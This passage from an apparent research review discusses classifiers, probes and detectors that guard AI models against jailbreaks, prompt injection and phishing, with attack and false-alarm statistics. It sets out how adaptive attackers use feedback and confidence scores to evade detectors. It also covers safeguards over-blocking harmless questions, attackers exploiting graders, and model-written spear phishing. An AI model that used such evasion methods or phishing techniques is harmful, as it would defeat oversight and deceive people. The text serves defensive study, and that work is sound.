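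On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks. It did better than the small first-stage classifier and almost as well as the one trained from Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better still. It also beat combining the two text classifiers, which takes more compute. The probe and the Haiku classifier differed more in which exchanges they scored as most suspicious than the two text classifiers did, so each could correct more of the other's mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used for testing, which makes the combination look better than it should, but equal weights did nearly as well.

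Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives another reason to use probes. It argues that an attacker can trick a model into giving a harmful answer but will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal activations. The 7,000 exchanges can't test that claim, because the people who wrote those attacks were not trying to get past a probe.

### The system in production

The final system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier trained from Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system takes a weighted average of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe's and 45% on the classifier's. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it block anything. The probe sent 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all traffic.

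| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries by testers | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
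| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the original pair. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, but this compares the final system's rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the first paper. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the first-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic, which makes the reduction about a third. The two intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one.

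Even at a flag rate as low as 0.05%, most flags may be false. In the earlier example of a service with 100 attacks among 1,000,000 exchanges, that rate would produce 500 flags, so at most a fifth of them could be real attacks. That is tolerable as long as each false alarm blocks only one answer.

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, and no universal jailbreak. A single vulnerability is too few to show that this system is more robust than the two before it. There is better evidence that the newer designs as a group are more robust than the old pair. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least this good would occur only about 4% of the time if they were no more robust. This calculation assumes that the testers' discoveries were independent and their efforts comparable,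 but Anthropic changed half of the questions and restructured the rewards before testing the last two systems.

Some failures came from software bugs rather than the classifiers' judgment. One apparently universal jailbreak in the first program relied on a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Cunningham and colleagues also found that bugs in the surrounding software can act as jailbreaks.

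### Why the detector has an advantage

Weapons of mass destruction are a narrow subject. Hardly anyone has an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, so harmful and harmless requests overlap little, and a classifier can block the subject with little effect on ordinary users. The narrow subject also makes the classifier easier to train, because the researchers can list most of what they want to block.

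However strange the prompt is, an attack fails unless the main model writes out usable instructions, and the classifier can read those too. The theorem about filters that run much faster than the model doesn't rule out checking the answer, because it concerns prompts whose meaning the filter has no time to work out. A small model can recognize a harmful answer in plain language even if it could not have written it. An attacker therefore has to disguise the answer as well as the request.

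Disguising a request to get it past a classifier also makes the model's answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% right. Under two attacks that had evaded the first-generation classifiers, it got 32.3% and 49%. Guessing would score 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

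This loss is particularly harmful to a novice, who can't tell which details are wrong. It also means that an attack success rate can overstate the danger if it counts answers that got past the classifier but are too poor to use. Sharma and colleagues observed something similar in their first program, where the most successful participants had mostly exploited the grader, either by asking for something more innocent than the original question or by producing very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected terms.

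But the loss of ability varied widely between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others that reduce ability less. The loss may also matter less as models improve. If a disguise removes half of a future model's ability, that model could still be more capable than Claude Opus 4 is without a disguise. More capable models might also be better at handling a disguise without losing track of the problem.

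These classifiers therefore succeed partly because they cover a narrow range of subjects and because attackers need long, accurate answers. Detection should be harder where the subject is broader, or where a short answer is enough to cause harm.

### Wider classifiers for Claude Fable

In June 2026, Anthropic extended its classifiers to more areas when it released Claude Fable 5, a model whose hacking ability it considered too dangerous to offer without strong safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes classifiers for cybersecurity, for most of biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on Claude's answers. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards use the same two stages, a probe on the model's activations followed by a classifier.

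When the classifiers flag a request, a less capable model, then Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Because the user still gets an answer, a false alarm does less harm, and Anthropic can set stricter thresholds. At launch, the classifiers intervened in just under 5% of sessions. This rate isn't directly comparable with the earlier system's 0.05% of queries, because a session can contain many queries. If a typical session had 20 independent exchanges, 5% per session would correspond to about 0.26% per exchange, still roughly five times the earlier rate.

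The early tests went well for the defenders. Participants in an outside bounty program found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Another tester tried single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. Because those attacks were fixed, this test gives little evidence about attackers who adapt. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress toward a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period. In the model's system card, Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

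SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model within days of its launch and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Amazon researchers then reported a method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

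Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that much weaker models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. The 99% figure measures performance against one known attack. The episode shows that a developer can retrain a small classifier within weeks, an advantage over a detector that stays fixed while attackers study it.

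Anthropic later proposed a severity scale for jailbreaks that scores how far an attack takes someone beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The rating of the same model output can fall from critical to trivial within a few years, once ordinary tools can do the same thing. The scale is a sensible way to measure danger, but it doesn't measure how well a classifier detects attacks. A classifier that misses a harmless jailbreak has still made a mistake, and an attacker may be able to build on it.

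### False alarms

The classifiers' wider coverage annoyed many users. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model, although the same question got a normal answer soon afterward. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of affected biology questions "sometimes comically" broad. A news report, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quotes a researcher who complained that even asking for a code review set off the safeguards, and another person who thought it better to start strict and relax later.

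The switching also made the model harder to evaluate. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's coding tool recorded each switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

Anthropic deliberately accepted many of these false alarms. It sets the threshold so that only requests that look clearly safe get through, and it calls the harmless requests that are blocked as a result a "safety margin". A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attack that moves the boundary a little may unlock only requests inside the margin, which are probably harmless. Anthropic says the jailbreaks reported by the end of June were of this kind.

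Better training can solve part of the problem. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the list of allowed and forbidden biology with advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85%, mostly on everyday questions about health and schoolwork. The company says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests but gives no figure for how many it misses, so some of the reduction could have come from letting more harmful requests through. The classifiers for Fable 5.1, released in September, raised fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, according to Anthropic, but were still more likely to intervene than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5.

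After the August update, Fable 5 still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. As with the questions about locks, legitimate and dangerous requests can look the same. For example, scientists developed the blood pressure drug captopril by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Security professionals use the same methods as criminals to break into systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic says the difference lies in who is doing the work and whether they are authorized, which the text of a request can't establish.

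For such cases, Anthropic relies on information from outside the exchange. It gives some vetted researchers and security organizations access to models with fewer restrictions, so a classifier no longer needs to infer who they are. It also keeps all Fable traffic for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. Its safeguards plan for an earlier group of models pairs the fast classifiers with slower, more powerful ones that look for jailbreaks offline. The offline classifiers can't block an answer the user has already read, but they can help Anthropic identify the attacker and retrain the fast classifiers before the next attempt.

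## Prompt-injection detectors against fixed and adaptive attackers

A prompt-injection detector can't just block dangerous subjects the way Anthropic's weapons classifiers do, because an injected instruction can be as ordinary as "Please send Priya the June invoice". It has to identify where the instruction came from, what the user wanted, and whether the writer is addressing the user or the assistant.

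Many detectors avoid this problem by looking for something simpler. A detector can look for phrases that are common in known attacks, but it will miss an injection that reads like ordinary office mail. Or it can flag every instruction in outside material, but this causes false alarms because ordinary office mail is full of instructions.

### Four detectors under adaptive attack

The 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked include four stand-alone detectors. PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI are small text classifiers based on BERT, an early language model. Their developers trained them on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a commercial Google product.

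The researchers tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent carries out office tasks and finds injected instructions in what its tools return, such as emails and files. They used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. An automated attacker had up to 800 tries at each one. After each try, it saw how the agent responded, whether the detector flagged the text and how confident the detector was. These are the results when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro:

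| Detector | User tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attacker | Median tries until success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attacker beat it in 71% of cases. PromptGuard and Model Armor rarely stopped even the fixed attack. The two detectors that did better against the fixed attack also cut the share of tasks the agent completed for its user from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the little robustness they saw would survive if operators tuned the detectors to an acceptable false positive rate.

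Many of the successful injections did not look harmful or openly try to override the user's request. A detector could catch them only by also flagging many harmless texts. Years earlier, detectors of altered images had failed against informed attackers in much the same way.

The detectors did slow the attacker down. In the cases where the attacker eventually succeeded, the median number of tries rose from 13 to between 21 and 46, but an automated attacker can make a few dozen tries with little effort.

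Changing the agent's model to GPT-5 Mini, with no detector, lowered the attacker's success rate from 100% to 75%, about as much as adding the best detector did. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini did not lower the rate further.

### What people could do

Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions but did not know whether a defense was present. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

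On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and people collectively in 100%. This comparison favors the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of participants succeeded, while the search ran only once. The search did about as well as a skilled individual. Of the three participants who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

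The contest also shows why success per attempt is a poor measure of a detector. On one task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of attempts succeeded with no detector and 23.8% succeeded with PromptGuard. This is probably because different people attempted the two versions, or because they had learned from one before trying the other, since a detector that only blocks texts can hardly have helped the attackers.

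### A contest over one email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger contest with a single kind of target. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 attempts against a simulated email assistant, using 208,095 distinct texts. Participants wrote emails that the assistant would read along with other messages, trying to make it send a particular message to a particular address. At one level of the contest, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email.

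Participants knew which defense they faced and how it worked. After each attempt, they learned whether the assistant had retrieved their email, whether the detector had flagged it, and whether the assistant had sent a message with the right address and content. They could not see the detector's score or the assistant's reply. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

The contest used three kinds of detector. The first was a text classifier that Microsoft uses in its products. The second, TaskTracker, was a linear probe that compares a model's activations before and after it reads outside text. The third was a language model instructed to flag injections. Some levels instead used spotlighting, which marks outside text so the assistant can tell it from the user's request, and some combined all the defenses.

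After the contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on every email that had made the assistant send a message, whether or not a detector had caught it at the time. They tested 25,323 emails from the first phase and 3,688 from the second, when participants faced improved defenses.

| Detector | Attacks flagged, first phase | Attacks flagged, second phase | Average attempts before a team's first success | Teams that beat it | Real emails flagged |
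|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60–68% | 43–49% | 89 | 60% | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76–95% | 90–99.8% | 159 | 44% | 4–6% |
| Language-model judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 | 32% | 5% |
| All combined | 99.8% | – | – | 17% | 10% |

The ranges cover two versions of the classifier and several models under TaskTracker. The share of teams comes from the level where the assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and the attackers had to steal the forecast. The last column uses 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

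The text classifier was the weakest by every measure except false alarms. In an earlier test, a simple BERT classifier reduced the success of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 8%, so participants wrote attacks that such classifiers could not handle. The judge was much better, but it costs much more to run. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the classifier. At the settings used in the contest, it flagged none of the real emails while the judge flagged 5%, so a lower threshold might have let it catch more attacks at the judge's rate of false alarms.

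The average number of attempts counts only teams that eventually succeeded. The number varied enormously between those teams, so a few very persistent ones may account for much of the difference between detectors.

### Does stacking detectors help?

Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that stacking defenses helped most. Nasr and colleagues write that adding filters or stacking detectors does not solve the underlying problem, and that their attacks worked even against several guardrails used together. The two groups measured different things, so their claims conflict less than they seem to.

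The 99.8% figure comes from replaying finished emails, so it is a static test even though people wrote the emails adaptively. Most levels of the contest used a single defense, so many of the writers had no reason to try to get past the others. The contest itself is a better measure of adaptive attack, and one in six of the teams that knew they faced the full stack beat it. That stack would count as broken under the rule Nasr and colleagues used in their own contest, where one success by anyone is enough.

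The researchers also combined different kinds of detectors. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested small text classifiers. In the email contest, the judge alone caught 99.4% of the replayed attacks, while the classifier and two versions of TaskTracker together caught only 95.6%.

Adding those three detectors to the judge reduced its misses from 0.6% to 0.2%, which is useful but much less than one might hope. Alone, the classifier missed 39.6% of attacks and the two versions of TaskTracker missed 23.9% and 11.9%. If the four detectors' misses had been independent, the share of attacks that got past all of them would have been

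0.396 × 0.239 × 0.119 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00007

That is about two of the 25,323 emails. The actual number was about 50, because the emails that fooled one detector were often also hard for the others. An attacker who searches for such emails would presumably find more.

The attackers also got different feedback. The automated attacker in the AgentDojo tests saw a confidence score, which shows whether a failed attempt was close, while the contest participants saw only whether the detector had flagged the email. But there were hundreds of participants, and they could keep trying for weeks.

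The target models may also matter. The email assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, both much weaker than Gemini 2.5 Pro. A weak assistant may fail to follow a subtle injection, which would force the attacker to write a blunter one that is easier to detect.

Nasr and colleagues tested each defense separately and reported no success rate for a stack of detectors. Their closest result is for the detector PIGuard combined with MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The attacker succeeded in 96% of cases against MetaSecAlign alone and in 64% when PIGuard was added. With PIGuard and the ordinary Llama model, the attacker succeeded in 61% of cases, so the special training gave no further protection when the detector was in use.

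Stacking looked best in the second phase of the email contest, when no team beat the full stack guarding GPT-4o-mini. By then, the organizers had also updated the detectors, tightened the assistant's instructions and blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks. The second phase was also shorter and drew a quarter as many attempts. Its leaderboard listed three teams that beat the full stack guarding Phi-3.

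Stacking also increases false alarms. The full stack flagged 10% of the real emails. If one email in 10,000 is an attack, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for every attack caught. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is too high for practical use without further tuning.

The evidence therefore supports stacking detectors to make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out, especially if one of the detectors is a capable judge, but not relying on a stack to stop every determined attacker. A good test would give an automated attacker hundreds of tries and a confidence score against a stack that includes the judge, with the false positive rate held at a usable level, but neither group ran one.

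### Does evading detection weaken the attack?

An attacker who rewords an injection to escape notice may also make it less effective, as happened with the disguised jailbreaks that lowered Claude Opus 4's test scores. The first phase of the email contest gives some evidence of this, since about 19% of flagged emails made the assistant try to send a message, compared with 4% of unflagged ones. Part of this difference may have nothing to do with evasion, because some participants sent harmless emails just to see how a detector would react, and levels that used only spotlighting had no detector to flag anything.

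Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) make stronger claims for detection in *PIShield*. Their detector is a linear probe on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the outside material. It checks whether that material contains an instruction, regardless of what the user asked for. They trained it on 10,000 clean texts and 10,000 with an added instruction. It missed an average of 1.4% of fixed attacks, flagged 0.5% of clean texts, and took about 0.03 seconds per text.

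The probe worked only on models trained to follow instructions. On the version of Llama without that training, it did badly at every layer. The probe seems to depend on the same training that makes a model likely to obey an injection.

The same tests show how much a detector's score can depend on the collection of attacks. PIGuard had stopped every fixed attack in the AgentDojo tests, but it missed 70% of the injections in these tests. It also flagged only 0.7% of the clean texts, although it had nearly halved the number of tasks the AgentDojo agent completed.

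Zou and colleagues then tested PIShield against an attacker with full access to both the detector and the target model, who tried to evade detection and make the target obey at the same time. PIShield still caught at least 98% of these attacks on each of four benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the two goals may conflict, because text that makes a model obey also appears more instruction-like to the detector.

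The attacker had excellent access but did not try very hard. Zou and colleagues used 100 texts per benchmark and 100 rounds of optimization, while Nasr and colleagues cite 500 rounds for the standard version of this kind of attack. Nasr and colleagues also consider such attacks unreliable against language models and generally recommend ones that work directly on the text. Zou and colleagues report how many attacks the probe missed but not how many of the altered texts still worked on the target, so their experiment can't show how much evading the probe weakens an attack.

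Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may also flag material that contains a legitimate instruction. That could be a large share of the messages in an office inbox, so the 0.5% false positive rate probably would not hold there.

*RedVisor* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a component with about 70 million parameters to a model with 7 or 8 billion. With the component on, the model reads the user's request together with the outside material and writes an explanation of any injection it finds. The component then switches off, and the model answers the user with the explanation in its context. On a test of general instructions, five standard kinds of attack succeeded 58% to 77% of the time against undefended models and at most 7% of the time with RedVisor.

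The researchers also tested an attacker who had full access and altered the text to make RedVisor report no injection. They measured how closely the text RedVisor marked as an injection matched the actual injection, with 1 being a perfect match. For the Llama version, this score fell from 0.94 to 0.82, while the attack success rate rose only from 3% to 5%. They infer that the changes needed to evade detection garbled the attack.

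That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. With a score of 0.82, RedVisor apparently still found most of the injected text, so the attacks may have failed because it caught them. The attacker also optimized only for evasion, so it had no reason to keep the injection working, and a garbled result would be unsurprising. A separate test used another attacker that optimized only for controlling the model.

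The automated attacker in the AgentDojo tests did have to achieve both goals, and it succeeded in 71% to 94% of cases. If evasion weakened those attacks, it did not weaken them enough to protect the agent. PIShield and RedVisor may be better detectors than the four in those tests, but neither paper tests its detector against that kind of attacker.

### A small detector for web pages

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same detector against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent reads web pages for its users, collected injections from live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. The benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of pages, and 32,187 of the pairs use these injections. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains the injection, so a detector can't score well just by recognizing the subjects that attacked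 pages tend to cover.

The researchers used 29,500 of the pairs to train BrowseSafe-Guard, which has 0.8 billion parameters. If f is the detector's score for a page, the training minimizes the ordinary classification error on both pages plus this term:

0.75 × ln(1 + e^(0.5 − f(attacked page) + f(clean page)))

The term is small when the attacked page scores well above its clean copy. It is about 0.36 if the attacked page scores 2 and the clean copy scores 1, and about 0.73 if both score 2. Because the pages differ only in the injection, training pushes the detector to respond to the injection.

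The table shows how several detectors performed on the HTML of the test pages. The true positive rates are calculated from the accuracy and false positive rates that Chen and colleagues report.

| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% |
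| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

BrowseSafe-Guard outperformed leading models that are far larger, and it cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for those models. Its lead was smaller when it read pages as simplified text, and it flagged 7.4% of clean pages in that format. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.9%, but the detector then caught only about 84% of attacks.

Two features of the comparison favor the small detector. It was trained on pages from the same collection as the test pages, while the larger models had only general instructions for spotting injections. Chen and colleagues also used three leading models to decide which pages contained an injection, and kept a page only if at least four of six votes agreed. The benchmark therefore probably lacks injections subtle enough to fool those models.

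Chen and colleagues then let an automated attacker revise the injections after seeing how an agent responded, with up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks. The original injections had succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, the rates ranged from 31% against Claude Sonnet 5 to 95% against Kimi K2.

They repeated the test on one agent, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with BrowseSafe-Guard checking each page before the agent read it.

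| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the original injection | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Success within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Success within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| User tasks completed when there was no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector blocked 94.5% of the pages with original injections, but the injections' success rate fell only from 4% to 1.4%. It would have fallen to about 0.2% if the detector had caught working injections as often as the rest. Working injections may be harder to detect. Blocking a page may also have achieved the attacker's goal in some cases, such as when the goal was to disrupt the user's task. The two success rates are based on only 41 successes without the detector and 14 with it.

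The detector mostly delayed adapted injections, raising the average number of attempts needed from about 10 to 17, with each failed attack counted as 64. It gave more protection when the attacker needed the agent to take an action that changed something, such as sending a message, lowering the success rate after 64 attempts from 82% to 67%.

The same benchmark shows that a model can recognize an injection and still follow it. Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to classify pages and, separately, to carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged the page when asked to classify it. A high figure is expected because most of the models flagged most attacked pages, but recognition alone still often failed to protect the agent.

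Liu and colleagues found that three smaller models never obeyed a standard injection when given a correct explanation of it before answering. Recognizing injections may therefore help a model only if something makes it check for them and gives it the result while it works. A separate monitor does this by blocking the page that contains the injection.

### What size, context and feedback contribute

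BrowseSafe-Guard shows that a detector needn't be large to do well on fixed attacks if its training data closely resemble them. The email contest suggests that a model's quality matters as well as its size. TaskTracker caught 76% of the first-phase attacks with Phi-3's activations and 88% with those of Phi-4, a newer model of the same size. In the second phase, 19 teams beat the Phi-3 version when it guarded a Phi-3 assistant, and 13 beat the Phi-4 version. Teams also needed far more attempts to beat the judge than the text classifier, but those two differ in design as well as size. There is little evidence so far about how much size alone helps against an adaptive attacker.

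Context should help with what text classifiers can't do. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend that future detectors check whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action. Chen and colleagues gave their detectors only the page, so the detectors' false positive rates might fall if they also received the user's task.

But attackers can adapt to defenses that use context. MELON, another of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the action probably came from the outside material. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, MELON stopped every fixed attack, but the adaptive attacker succeeded in 89% of cases. Context also doesn't reveal every attack. If a user tells an assistant to do whatever Priya's email asks, the detector can identify her instructions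 as part of the task, but it can't determine from the text whether someone has broken into her account.

Feedback and repeated attempts made the largest difference in these tests. Eight independent attempts against BrowseSafe-Guard, each with a 1.4% chance of success, would have produced at least one success about 10% of the time. The attacker succeeded within eight tries in 60% of cases because it used each failure to write a better injection. Knowledge of the defense also helped. Against MELON guarding Llama 3.3 70B, the attacker succeeded in 76% of cases without knowing about the defense and in 95% with full knowledge of it.

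Besides limiting attempts, operators can hide the detector's confidence scores. Someone who sends an injection to a stranger's assistant may also never learn whether it worked, unlike someone writing jailbreaks in their own chat window. But an attacker can often open an account with the same assistant and practice there. If anyone can download the detector, as with PromptGuard, they can practice on their own computer, where the operator sees none of the failures.

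## Phishing emails and manipulative replies

Unlike a prompt injection, which targets an AI system, a phishing email targets a person. The sender poses as someone trustworthy to get the reader to click a link, open a file or enter a password. Tailoring the email to one recipient is called spear phishing. Language models can both write phishing emails and look for them, so researchers can test the same model in both roles.

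### One model as writer and detector

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 volunteers, mainly through universities. The volunteers expected marketing emails and did not know that the researchers would record whether they clicked a link. The click rate was 12% for a lightly edited spam email, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for personalized emails by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 56% when people could correct Claude's work.

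Each group had only about 25 people, so each of the higher rates could easily be off by 18 percentage points. The journal version of the study, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), also reports a formatting error in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Oddly, 72% of the people who received those 11 emails clicked, which leaves about 5 clicks on the other 13, or 38%. It is therefore uncertain how closely Claude matched the experts.

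The researchers then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o rate how suspicious 381 emails were, and counted an email as flagged if it scored above 50%.

| Emails | Number | Flagged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Flagged by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 18 | 0% | 11% |
| Written by Claude for the volunteers | 51 | 100% | 15% |
| Written by five models for invented people | 250 | 100% | 18% |
| Written by human experts | 9 | 100% | 55% |
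| Ordinary phishing, mostly from databases | 53 | 81% | 69% |

Claude caught 97.25% of the phishing emails, including every one it had written. GPT-4o caught only 14% of the ones it had written, so being able to write phishing emails does not make a model good at spotting them.

Claude's result is impressive, but the test was fairly easy. Claude raised no false alarms, but with only 18 genuine emails, that is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 15%. The model-written emails all came from the same instruction template, so they may have shared features that the genuine ones lacked. Nobody revised an email after Claude flagged it.

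Screening an email was also cheaper than writing one, at 0.3 to 0.9 cents compared with about 4 cents. But a defender has to screen every email. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, the defender spends $3 to $9 for each phishing email that arrives, about 75 to 225 times what the attacker spent on it. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening would still prevent losses greater than its cost.

### Larger tests of writing

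*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) reports a much larger experiment on 7,741 employees of a German university, run during its regular phishing training. Open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote personalized emails for about 3 cents each, and about 10% of recipients clicked. When a phishing researcher personalized the emails, spending seven minutes per person, 24% clicked. About 4% clicked on generic emails, whether a person or a model wrote them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), a study of about 9,000 employees at another university, also found that emails by models and by people were about equally effective.

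The human advantage in personalized emails is probably due to the small models that Czybik and colleagues used. They chose models an attacker could run privately, and in a small trial ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The university had warned employees to expect phishing, which would have lowered all the click rates.

The researchers conclude that personalization nearly tripled the click rate, but most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information online. Among employees who had some online, about 6% clicked on generic emails, so personalization less than doubled the rate.

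More public information about a target did not always make phishing emails more effective. Employees with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of personalized emails, while those with the least clicked on 12.7%. When the models had more material, they paraphrased more and departed further from the facts about the person.

Accurate details about a target's job may make phishing emails more effective. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, asked 180 US workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails using four levels of detail. Each added level raised the odds that a participant would choose "open the link" by 28%. If 20% chose it at the lowest level, about 34% would choose it at the highest. But the participants knew the emails were simulated phishing. Wrong or vague details also made them suspicious.

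None of these experiments used a leading 2026 model to write the emails, so they may understate what attackers can do now.

### Detectors that rely on one clue

*The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 fairly cheap models on 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the phishing emails around real malicious links. Each model acted as an email assistant that had to follow or block the links. Litvak varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model.

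The table compares the average for six general prompts, such as one that stressed security and one that stressed efficiency, with the best result from three prompts that named specific warning signs. The main sign was a mismatch between the sender's domain and the link's.

| Model | Phishing blocked, general prompts | Legitimate blocked, general prompts | Phishing blocked, specific prompt | Legitimate blocked, specific prompt |
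|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 15% | 94% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 11% | 96% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 95% | 52% | 93% | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 95% | 81% | 91% | 7% |

With general prompts, the models that caught nearly all the phishing also blocked at least half of the legitimate emails. With a specific prompt, GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, did about as well as GPT-5.2. Litvak picked each model's best prompt using the same emails the models were tested on, which inflates the results a little, but not nearly enough to explain the improvement.

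However, the specific prompts worked partly because the sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. GPT-4o-mini caught only 30% of the 73 phishing emails in which the attacker used a domain they controlled for both the sender's address and the link. It also blocked 72 of 100 extra legitimate emails that linked to another site, as video call invitations often do.

When models explained why they had let such phishing emails through, 98% of the explanations were consistent with trusting the matching domains. Litvak concludes that the models followed their instructions correctly but lacked information, such as how recently the domain was registered. A larger model given the same email would also lack this information.

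Other detectors also do worse when the writer adapts. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 3 did well on ordinary phishing emails but were substantially less accurate on emails refined to evade them.

### Why clicks and detections don't compare

The 43-point gap between Claude's 97% detection rate and its 54% click rate does not measure how much better it is at recognizing phishing than at writing it, because the detection rate is a share of emails and the click rate is a share of people. Also, someone who does not click has not necessarily recognized the fraud. In the first study by Heiding and colleagues, only 60 of the 101 volunteers clicked or claimed their reward within a week, so some of the others may never have read the email.

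Both rates also depend on choices that have little to do with a model's skill. The click rate depends on the offer, the timing and whether anyone has warned the recipients, and the detection rate depends on the threshold for flagging an email. The researchers also asked Claude directly whether each email was suspicious, while the volunteers were just reading their mail.

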